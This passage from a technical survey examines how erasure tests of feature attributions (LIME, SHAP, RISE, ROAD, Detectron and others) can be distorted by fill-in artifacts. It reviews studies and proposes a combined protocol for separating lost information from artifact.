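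Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, explain the decisions of classifiers that label images of faces as real or fake. These classifiers are the models being explained and aren't used to detect erased inputs. The researchers search for tiny pixel changes that make the classifier label a fake face "real". To explain the original decision, LIME or SHAP then replaces parts of the face with the same parts of the altered copy. The researchers argue that this avoids off-distribution inputs because the copy looks like the original and no pixel changes by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

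| Study | What fills the gap | Evidence of being in-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Diffusion model, nudged away from the original class | Energy detector; similarity to the original image |
| Cohen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, prompted with the runner-up class | Example images; distance from a random ranking |
| Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh | Language model, asked to fit another label | Likelihood under the studied model |
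| Tsigos and colleagues | Pixels from an altered copy that fools the model | Visual similarity; a limit on pixel changes |

None of these researchers asked people to rate the filled-in inputs or trained a detector to recognise them.

### Restored evidence

Better generators restore the erased input more often. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that erases one word at a time, uses BERT to predict likely replacements, and averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by likelihood. Across three datasets, BERT's top prediction was the erased word 49% to 65% of the time. When "hot" is erased from "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997. The average is then almost exactly the original score, so "hot" gets an importance near zero.

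This happens whatever the classifier does with the word. The researchers randomised the classifier's last layer three times, and the importance of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time.

The result is correct by the standard of the completion average, because the other words already imply "hot". But an auditor can't tell from it which words the classifier uses, just as in the earlier example of two identical features.

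FUD's image scores have a related weakness. Besides the energy detector, Zhu and colleagues used seven measures of image quality, which all compare the filled-in image with the original. On one of them, where 1 means identical, FUD averaged 0.75 and filling with zeros averaged 0.27. When FUD replaced half of the pixels according to integrated gradients, the score reached 0.95. A fill-in that restored every erased pixel would get a perfect score, even though it removed nothing. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the fill-in is a natural image with new content or a copy of the original.

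Pham and colleagues also found that explanation methods score better when the test uses the same fill-in as they do. On film reviews, the BERT-based method came last of four when the test deleted words, but first when the test replaced them with BERT's guesses. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which did well in a test that used its generator, may have benefited in the same way. A realistic fill-in doesn't remove this bias, so agreement between an explanation and a test is more convincing if the two fill gaps differently.

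### Evidence for another class

A generator can also add content that was not in the original image. Rong and colleagues filled in missing pixels in small photographs with a generative adversarial network, a generator trained against a detector, and noticed that one dog gained patterns on its body. When 90% of the pixels were missing, the network produced visible defects.

Natural completions vary, so a replacement can add new content without causing an artifact. An artifact arises when the generator produces some kinds of content too often. If half of the natural completions of a review are positive but the generator writes a positive one 80% of the time, every text may read well and the average score will still be too high. A single completion can also mislead, because its score may be far from the average even if the completion is natural. Averaging over many completions fixes this, but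 it doesn't correct how often the generator produces each kind of content.

Cohen and colleagues, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, deliberately add evidence for another class. They test whether new content in the chosen places can change the prediction. That is a reasonable question, but the tests don't measure what the old content contributed. Chat models' edits of their own inputs have the same limitation.

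The outcome also depends on how effective the editor is. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways to edit a text so that a BERT classifier changes its answer. Large language models wrote the most natural edits but often failed to change the answer. Methods that substitute words using the classifier's internals changed it more often, but their edits were less natural. A fluent edit that fails to change the answer is therefore weak evidence that the words it replaced were unimportant.

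Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results may show the opposite problem. On film-review sentences, with the fine-tuned model and the smallest editor, the editor had to change 33.5% of the tokens when it followed one gradient-based ranking and 44.6% when it followed a random one. On news articles, the figures were 42.9% and 44.0%. The attributions may have been poor there, or an editor may be able to write "sports" into an article about business almost anywhere, so that the ranking hardly matters.

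### The shape of the mask

When an attribution method marks the object in an image, the marked positions also show the object's outline. Rong and colleagues tested how much that outline reveals about the class. They turned the attributions for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into black-and-white maps of the erased positions, then trained a network on the maps alone. For one variant of integrated gradients, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

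They explain the effect with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $\tilde{x}$ the filled-in image. Then

$$I(\tilde{x};C) = I(\tilde{x};C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid \tilde{x})$$

The left side is everything the filled-in image reveals about the class. On the right, the first term is what the image reveals to someone who already knows the mask, the second is what the mask reveals by itself, and the last is what the mask would add for someone who already has the image. If every gap is grey, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and the left side includes everything the mask reveals about the class. If the fill-in hides the mask well enough, the last two terms nearly cancel.

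ROAD is meant to hide the erasure without much computation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal neighbours. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise.

The new fill-in made the test more consistent. With grey fill-ins and retraining, eight attribution methods ranked one way when the most important pixels were erased first and an unrelated way when the least important were erased first (a correlation of −0.01). With ROAD's fill-in, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.15 when the most important pixels were erased first. Consistent rankings can still share an error, but the earlier disagreement plausibly came from a leak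 that depends on the order of erasure. Researchers still use ROAD for this reason, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

As in the earlier left-or-right example, the leak matters most after retraining. A fixed classifier hasn't learned what each outline means, although it may still respond to a smooth patch in the shape of a bird. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids most of the problem by using altered images whose clean originals are available. It fills the marked region with pixels from the original, so the outline leaves little trace.

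### Changes too small to notice

Adversarial changes are small alterations chosen to make a model err. They are the clearest case of a fill-in that looks natural but still changes the score for the wrong reason. After Tsigos and colleagues replace part of a fake face, it looks practically the same to a person, so if the classifier's answer changes, the cause is probably the attack and not missing evidence. This is less certain than it would be for photographs of animals, because the evidence that a face is fake may consist of faint pixel patterns, which the attack could erase.

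Tsigos and colleagues report that their fill-in improved LIME's explanations. They tested each explanation by attacking the parts of the face it ranked highest. For one type of fake, attacking the top three parts reduced the classifier's accuracy to 19.7% with ordinary LIME and to 5.6% with the new version. But the new version had used the same kind of attack to find those parts. The researchers reply that the new version alters the whole face, while the test alters only a few parts. Both steps still favour the places where this particular attack works, so the bias that Pham and colleagues describe remains.

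A trained detector may miss such changes, but if they shift the average score for a fixed class, the best possible detector will find them, because the score itself then works as a detector. Anyone who uses a detector to justify a fill-in should therefore give it the studied model's score as an input and compare the fill-ins with natural completions.

This can happen without anyone intending an attack. Chang and colleagues searched for the smallest region whose replacement destroys a classifier's score, and separately for the smallest region that preserves it. The search for destructive regions produced more artifacts. They suspect that destroying the score is easier because raising the score of any of the 999 other classes lowers the original one, a freedom that adversarial attacks also exploit. FUD's nudge uses the studied classifier's gradient and could have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues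 say that keeping only the unimportant pixels would amplify adversarial effects, which is one reason they don't run the test in that direction.

### Traces of the generator

A strict detector can reject a fill-in that has none of these faults. For example, one detector that Nebioglu and colleagues studied responded to a generator's compression and decoding, and hardly at all to the generated content. Stable Diffusion also works on a compressed version of the whole image, and Cohen and colleagues enlarged each image before repainting it and shrank it afterwards. A detector trained on their images might therefore recognise a repainted image from the pixels that the mask kept.

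There is little evidence on how visible such traces are in erasure tests. For the pixel-by-pixel detector that Rong and colleagues trained, generated pixels were even harder to spot than ROAD's noisy averages. But the detector had only three layers and the images were tiny, so a stronger one might do far better.

The effect of the generator's traces depends on the studied model. A bird classifier may well be unaffected by them, and in Blücher and colleagues' comparison of two ResNet-50s, generated content disturbed both models less than flat colours did. A classifier of fake faces is trained to detect this kind of trace, so generated content could raise its score for "fake" wherever it appears. A simple control is to pass complete images through the generator's compression and decoding, with nothing erased, and run the studied model on the result. If its scores hardly change, the part of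 the detector's success that comes from traces of compression and decoding has little bearing on the score drop.

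## Which methods can estimate or reduce the artifact in a drop?

Researchers can put an upper limit on the artifact, subtract part of it, or estimate it with a second model. These methods measure how the studied model or a copy of it responds, which a detector alone cannot do. Each relies on an assumption that can fail, so it is safer to combine several. Giving less weight to erased inputs that look unusual is simpler but works less well, because the weight doesn't depend on how the model responds to them.

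### A limit from the least important pixels

If a classifier stays accurate when someone blurs the pixels that matter least to it, blurring in itself probably does little damage. Brocki and Chung turn this reasoning into an upper limit on the artifact. They blur the pixels of each image in two orders and add up the accuracy that the classifier loses. Let $F$ be the loss when the most important pixels go first, and $U$ the loss when the least important go first. Each consists of lost information and an artifact:

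$$F = F_I + F_A \qquad\qquad U = U_I + U_A$$

Only $F$ and $U$ can be measured. The limit on $F_A$ follows in three steps.

1. Assume that blurring never helps the classifier by removing information, so $U_I$ is not negative. Then $U_A \le U$.
2. Estimate how much the artifact differs between the two orders. Important pixels may form a solid patch while unimportant ones are scattered, and the two shapes may disrupt the network differently. Brocki and Chung therefore blur each image with a mask from another, randomly chosen image. They also shift the mask by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, because the objects in these photographs tend to be in the centre. A borrowed mask has no connection with what matters in the new image, so both orders should lose about the same information. The remaining difference in lost accuracy, $F^s - U^s$, should then equal $F_A - U_A$.
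3. Combine the two results:

$$F_A \;\approx\; U_A + (F^s - U^s) \;\le\; U + (F^s - U^s) \;=\; \delta$$

The lost information $F_I$ therefore lies between $F - \delta$ and $F$. Brocki and Chung took $U$ from squared SmoothGrad, the attribution method whose lowest-ranked pixels did the least damage when erased. This method averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image. They also counted negative values of $F^s - U^s$ as zero, which makes the limit more conservative.

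Brocki and Chung tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the share of blurred pixels rises from zero to 20% or 40%, calculated from their figures.

| Ranking | Loss, up to 20% | Artifact, at most | Loss, up to 40% | Artifact, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 19.0 | 2.0 | 31.5 | 4.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.0 | 1.5 | 37.0 | 4.0 |
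| SmoothGrad | 30.0 | 1.0 | 43.3 | 2.5 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 28.5 | 1.0 | 42.0 | 2.5 |
| Random | 10.5 | 4.0 | 20.3 | 7.5 |

If the assumptions hold, the artifact was too small to change the order of the methods at 20% erasure. At 40%, the ranges for SmoothGrad and its squared version overlap. The artifact could account for over a third of the drop under a random ranking, compared with a tenth or less for the real methods at 20%.

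The assumption in step 1 fails when the lowest-ranked pixels are evidence against the correct class. Suppose blurring them raises accuracy by 3 points by removing the counter-evidence, and lowers it by 4 because blur disrupts the network. The measured loss is 1 point, so the limit would be 1 although the artifact is 4. In Brocki and Chung's later experiments with networks trained on erased images, scores rose when the pixels with negative attributions were erased first, which suggests that this happens. The ResNet-50 results are less vulnerable to this problem because their rankings ignore the sign of a contribution, so the lowest-ranked pixels are mostly ones that the network hardly responds to.

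Step 2 is harder to defend. Brocki and Chung argue that blurring artifacts, unlike adversarial changes, are not specific to one image, so a borrowed mask should cause about the same amount. But gradient methods give the highest ranks to the pixels the network is most sensitive to in that image, and changing those pixels is closer to an adversarial attack than changing others. Blur also changes sharp edges much more than plain background. A borrowed mask moves the blur away from the sensitive pixels and many of the edges, so it may miss the part of the artifact that matters most.

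### Subtracting one drop from another

A random ranking of the features gives a baseline for the disruption that any erasure causes. Blücher and colleagues build this into their measure for pixel flipping. Let $M$ be the area under the score curve when the most important patches go first, $L$ the area when the least important go first, and $R$ the area for a random order. A good attribution has a small $M$ and a large $L$, so its gains over the random order are $R - M$ and $L - R$. Their sum is the symmetric relevance gain:

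$$(R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

The random baseline cancels out, which is useful because the baseline limits what each gain can show by itself. If a fill-in ruins most images, $R$ is close to zero and $R - M$ can barely distinguish a good attribution from a bad one. If the model tolerates the fill-in very well, $L - R$ has the same problem. As expected, the gap between attribution methods correlated with $R$, at 0.88 when the most important patches were removed first and −0.92 when the least important were.

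Blücher and colleagues ranked five attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs in each of 40 set-ups, which combined four patch sizes, five fill-ins and two ResNet-50 networks. The separate orders produced 17 and 23 different rankings, while the symmetric gain produced 7, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Individual scores were also more stable with the symmetric gain. For layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, the variance across set-ups was 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate gains but 0.0005 for their sum.

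The subtraction removes only the artifact that both orders share. Write $m_{\text{top}}$ and $m_{\text{low}}$ for the completion averages after erasing the top-ranked and lowest-ranked features, and $a_{\text{top}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ for the artifacts. Each erased input's score is its completion average minus its artifact, so the difference between the two scores is

$$(m_{\text{low}} - m_{\text{top}}) + (a_{\text{top}} - a_{\text{low}})$$

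Suppose that lost information lowers the score by 0.30 when the top-ranked fifth of an image is erased, and by 0.05 when the bottom-ranked fifth is erased. If the artifact adds 0.20 to both drops, the difference between them is 0.25, exactly the difference due to lost information. If the bottom-ranked patches are scattered in a pattern that disrupts the network more, and their artifact is 0.35, the difference between the drops shrinks to 0.10. If the top-ranked patches cause the larger artifact, the difference is too large. The same applies to subtracting the drop for a random order.

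Scores also have a floor. When erasing almost any patch destroys the model's confidence, both scores are near zero, and so is their difference, however good the attribution is.

Brocki and Chung scored nine variants of attribution methods by the same area between the two curves. For an ordinary network on photographs of food, squared SmoothGrad scored highest at 31.2, and gradients multiplied by the input scored lowest at 8.7. For a network trained on erased images, squared SmoothGrad scored almost the same, 31.3, but gradients multiplied by the input rose to 66.0 and overtook it. The artifact could plausibly explain much of this reversal, but not necessarily all of it, because the two networks may rely on different pixels. Agreement between many set-ups is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because an error they all share would not make them disagree.

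### Random deletions of equal size

A random control should match the tested erasure as closely as possible. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) use an unusually careful version in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, which studies models that score surveillance footage for crimes and accidents. One network summarises each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. A diffusion model then uses the graph to regenerate the scoring model's input features. The researchers removed every chain leading to an outcome, such as a collision or an arrest, from the graph and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random nodes.

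They measured the effect by the change in AUC, which here is the probability that an anomalous frame scores higher than a normal one. Removing the outcome chains lowered the AUC of six scoring models by 4.23 to 6.78 points. Removing random nodes had effects ranging from a 1.13-point loss to a 1.45-point gain. Regenerating the features with the complete graph lowered the AUC by at most 0.30 points, so regeneration did not cause the drop seen when the outcome chains were removed.

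Deletions of equal size can disrupt the input unequally, so D'Amicantonio and Bondarev also measured how much each deletion changed the features. The median squared change was 0.009 for the outcome chains and 0.020 for the random deletion. Yet deleting the outcome chains caused an average loss of 5.76 points, while the average loss from the random deletion was slightly below zero. On anomalous videos alone, the two deletions changed the features by about the same amount.

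The control can also reveal a bad generator. When the researchers trained the diffusion model to push the versions with and without outcomes apart, removing the outcome chains no longer lowered one scoring model's score, but removing random nodes lowered it by 42.48 points. That scoring model was responding to strange features rather than to missing outcomes.

Even in the successful version, part of the contrast between the two deletions may come from what the graph network learned about anomalies rather than from what the scoring models rely on. The graph network learned to change its summary strongly when the outcomes disappear, through training that used labels marking which videos were anomalous. Without this training, both deletions had small effects that were statistically indistinguishable.

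For a film review, a matched control masks as many random words as an attribution method selects, in runs of the same length. The resulting drop is not pure artifact, because random words also carry information. But for a fixed class, the effect of losing that information averages to zero over all reviews, so the average drop is the average artifact. If the mean score for "positive" falls from 0.50 to 0.38, the average artifact for that class is 0.12. This average can miss artifacts that cancel out, and it doesn't show disruption that occurs only at the words the attribution method selects.

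Comparisons between models need similar controls. Marcu (2022) reports in *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion* that artifacts from distorting images bias measurements of how well image models handle hidden objects.

### Training copies to disagree

People who monitor deployed models have a related problem, because many changes in incoming data are harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue that an alarm should go off only when the model's expected loss rises by more than a chosen tolerance. Their test needs true labels for some of the new inputs, but an erased review has no obvious true label, and its loss measured against the original label would include the effect of lost information.

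Detectron, the method that Ginsberg and colleagues propose for finding harmful changes, needs no labels for the new data. It tests whether the training data determine the model's answers there:

1. Take the original classifier, its training data and a small batch of new inputs.
2. Train a further model of the same type to stay correct on the training data while disagreeing with the original classifier on the new inputs.
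3. Repeat this with up to five models. Each one works only on the inputs where the earlier models failed to disagree.
4. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one model disagrees with the original.
5. Do the same for 100 batches of unseen natural inputs, and raise an alarm if the share for the new inputs is higher than in 95% of those batches.

If the original predicts class $k$ out of $N$ classes for a new input, the loss that rewards disagreement is

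$$-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \ne k} \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the further model's probability for class $c$. The loss is smallest when that model spreads its probability evenly over all the other classes. For a batch of $n$ new inputs, this loss has a weight of $1/(n+1)$, so that disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than one more correct answer on the training data.

A model can hardly change its answer on a new input that closely resembles the training data without making mistakes on natural inputs, but it can easily change an answer that nothing in training constrains. A second version of the test averages the predictions of the original and further models and measures how uncertain the result is. This version was usually more sensitive.

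The table compares this second version with two alternatives, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The new data are photographs collected later for the same ten classes (CIFAR-10.1), tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17), and records of heart patients from other health systems. Each cell gives the share of trials in which the method detected the change, first with 10 new inputs and then with 50.

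| New data | Classifier two-sample test | Ordinary models from different random starts | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 3%, 4% | 33%, 68% | 35%, 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 11%, 59% | 14%, 82% | 97%, 100% |
| Heart disease | 15%, 98% | 13%, 64% | 45%, 100% |

All three changes made the original classifiers substantially less accurate, so the results show that Detectron is sensitive to harmful changes, but not whether it also flags harmless ones. Detectron can miss harmful changes when the type of model is so flexible that the further models can disagree on natural inputs too. Training the further models for too long has a similar effect, because they eventually memorise how to disagree on every batch.

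Detectron could be applied to erased inputs by using them as the new batch, though Ginsberg and colleagues did not test this. If further models could easily change the answers on these inputs while keeping the answers on natural ones, training would not have determined the scores on the erased inputs. The drop might then depend on accidents such as the random seed, which is the problem Hase and colleagues describe.

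Applying Detectron directly to reviews with mask tokens would probably fail. A further model could learn to change its answer whenever the token appears without losing accuracy on natural reviews, so Detectron would just detect the token. Detectron would be better used to check a classifier trained on randomly masked reviews, because a further model that changed its answer for every masked review would then lose accuracy on the training data. If further models could still easily disagree with the classifier on reviews masked using an attribution method, the random masks had not prepared the classifier for those reviews.

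Lost information would still be a complication. If the remaining words support both classes almost equally, changing the answer is easy and reasonable. The natural inputs used for comparison should therefore include reviews on which the classifier is as unsure as it is on the erased ones. Even then, Detectron would measure how loosely training constrains the scores, not how large the artifact is or whether it raises or lowers them.

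### Discounting inputs that look unusual

A more direct approach reduces the influence of every erased input that looks abnormal. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues multiply the model's score for each erased image by an inlier score, which is meant to approximate the probability that the image comes from the natural data. To compute it, they train a separate network on natural images and measure how closely an image's features match those of the nearest class. Let $h$ be that similarity, $x$ the original image and $\tilde{x}$ the erased one. The inlier score is

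$$s(\tilde{x}) = \frac{h(\tilde{x}) - h(\text{grey})}{h(x) - h(\text{grey})}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The original image therefore gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0.

They add this weight to several explanation methods. RISE, for example, covers an image with many random masks and sums them, weighting each by the model's score for the partly covered image. The new version weights each mask by $f(\tilde{x}) \times s(\tilde{x})$ instead. They also change the erasure test. The usual deletion measure is the area under the curve of the model's score as the top-ranked pixels disappear, and a lower area is better. Their version plots $f(\tilde{x}) \times s(\tilde{x})$ instead of the model's score alone.

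The next table shows results for a ResNet-50. Each cell gives the result before and after adding the weight to the explanation method. The occlusion method slides a grey patch over the image and records each drop.

| Method | Images | Usual deletion measure | Weighted deletion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | ImageNet | 0.116 → 0.113 | 0.075 → 0.070 |
| RISE | Pascal VOC | 0.187 → 0.212 | 0.120 → 0.083 |
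| Occlusion | ImageNet | 0.179 → 0.152 | 0.111 → 0.084 |
| Occlusion | Pascal VOC | 0.183 → 0.251 | 0.113 → 0.104 |

A second network, VGG16, brought the number of comparisons to eight. Adding the weight to the explanations improved their scores on the weighted measure in all eight, though one gain was negligible, but improved their scores on the usual measure in only three. The weighted measure is biased towards these explanations because they contain the same weight. Pham and colleagues found the same bias with matching fill-ins.

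The weight helped more on about 7% of images. The model's score for these images hardly changed under any mask, so RISE produced nearly the same map whatever they showed. On such ImageNet images, the highest-scoring pixel of the ResNet-50's explanation fell inside the hand-drawn box around the object 79% of the time without the weight and 95% with it. Participants in a 39-person study also preferred the weighted explanations, but they compared maps for images on which the two versions visibly differed, so their preferences are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. The published version, *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), describes the performance as superior in most cases.

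The weight $s$ cannot correct a drop that is too large. Because $s$ is never above 1, it can only lower the erased input's score, which enlarges the drop. This helps if the model is overconfident on strange inputs, but increases the error if strangeness has already lowered the score. In the film review whose score fell from 0.7 to 0.4, lost information accounted for 0.1 of the drop and the artifact for 0.2. An inlier score of 0.5 would reduce the erased review's score to 0.2 and enlarge the drop to 0.5, further from the correct 0.1.

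The weight also doesn't depend on how the studied model responds to the input. The two ResNet-50 networks that Blücher and colleagues compared responded very differently to constant patches, but the weight would down-weight the same erased images equally for both. It may also down-weight natural images, because a photograph of an empty meadow might not closely match any class. A low inlier score can therefore reflect a missing object rather than a strange image, so the weight partly penalises lost information.

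### A combined protocol

The proposed protocol below combines four checks on one erasure test. The example is a sentiment classifier whose score for the original class falls by 0.30 on average when mask tokens replace the highest-ranked 10% of words in each review.

1. Save the mask for every review, so that each later step can erase exactly the same words.
2. Mask equally many random words, in runs of the same length, and record the average drop. Also compare the average score for "positive" over all reviews before and after, since that change is entirely artifact.
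3. Fill the gaps from step 1 with text from a language model. Generate several versions of each review and average the classifier's scores.
4. Train a copy of the classifier to predict the original classifier's score for a full review from a randomly masked version of that review. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average score given the visible words, so an ideal copy would output the completion average. The original score minus the copy's output for the masked review is then an estimate of the lost information.
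5. Use the language model to fill random gaps too, and train a detector to tell the results from natural reviews. Give it the mask and the classifier's score for "positive", but not the original label. There is no point in testing the masked reviews, because any detector can recognise the mask token.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 keep the same words visible, so they have the same completion average. The difference between the drop with mask tokens and the drop with generated text is therefore a difference in artifact. The table shows five patterns of results with invented figures, and the drop with mask tokens is 0.30 in every row.

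| Drop, random words masked | Drop, generated text | Lost information, estimated by the copy | Detector accuracy on generated text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.53 | Nearly all lost information |
| 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.53 | Mostly artifact, because mask tokens disrupt the classifier anywhere |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.53 | Mostly artifact, but only at the highest-ranked words |
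| 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.53 | Mostly lost information, but a ranking not much better than random |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.80 | Probably lost information, with an unreliable language model |

In the second row, mask tokens lower the score by 0.20 more than generated text does, and the estimate of the artifact from the copy is 0.19. The two estimates agree, so about two thirds of the drop is artifact. The estimates are the same in the third row, but someone who ran only the random control would have concluded that mask tokens are harmless. The random control could miss the artifact if the attribution method selects places where the classifier is easy to disrupt, and the control with borrowed masks might miss it for the same reason.

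A large drop for random words can come from the masking itself or from the information it removes. In the second row, the average score for "positive" would probably shift, and the copy would estimate that random masks lose little information. In the fourth row, that average should stay the same, and the copy should estimate that random masks lose about 0.2. Almost any tenth of the words would then matter to the classifier, so the attribution would deserve little credit for finding words that matter.

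The detector helps decide how far to trust the generated text. If 0.53 is close to the best possible accuracy, the average size of the artifact from generated text is at most 0.06 for random gaps. This limit doesn't strictly apply to gaps that an attribution method chose. At an accuracy of 0.80, the limit is 0.60, which rules out very little. That doesn't prove that the generated text misleads the classifier, but it is a reason to prefer the copy when the two disagree, as in the fifth row. One possible cause is that the language model keeps restoring the most predictable word, so little of the evidence disappears.

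The tester should also check the copy on new reviews with random masks, for example by collecting the cases where it predicts about 0.6 and seeing whether the original classifier's scores for the full reviews also average about 0.6. This check does not work for masks from an attribution method, because the full reviews are then no longer random completions of the visible words. A copy can therefore pass and still be wrong about those masks, especially if they are rare among random ones. All the figures in the table are averages, so opposite artifacts in positive and negative reviews could cancel out, and the tester should look at the two groups separately.

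Step 4 needs only natural reviews and the classifier's scores for them, so an outside auditor can train the copy without access to the classifier's internals. Because the auditor never sends the classifier an erased review in this step, a hidden switch like the one in the attacks on LIME and SHAP would not be triggered. The estimate still approximates the completion average, so a feature the classifier ignores can receive credit if it is closely linked to one the classifier uses.
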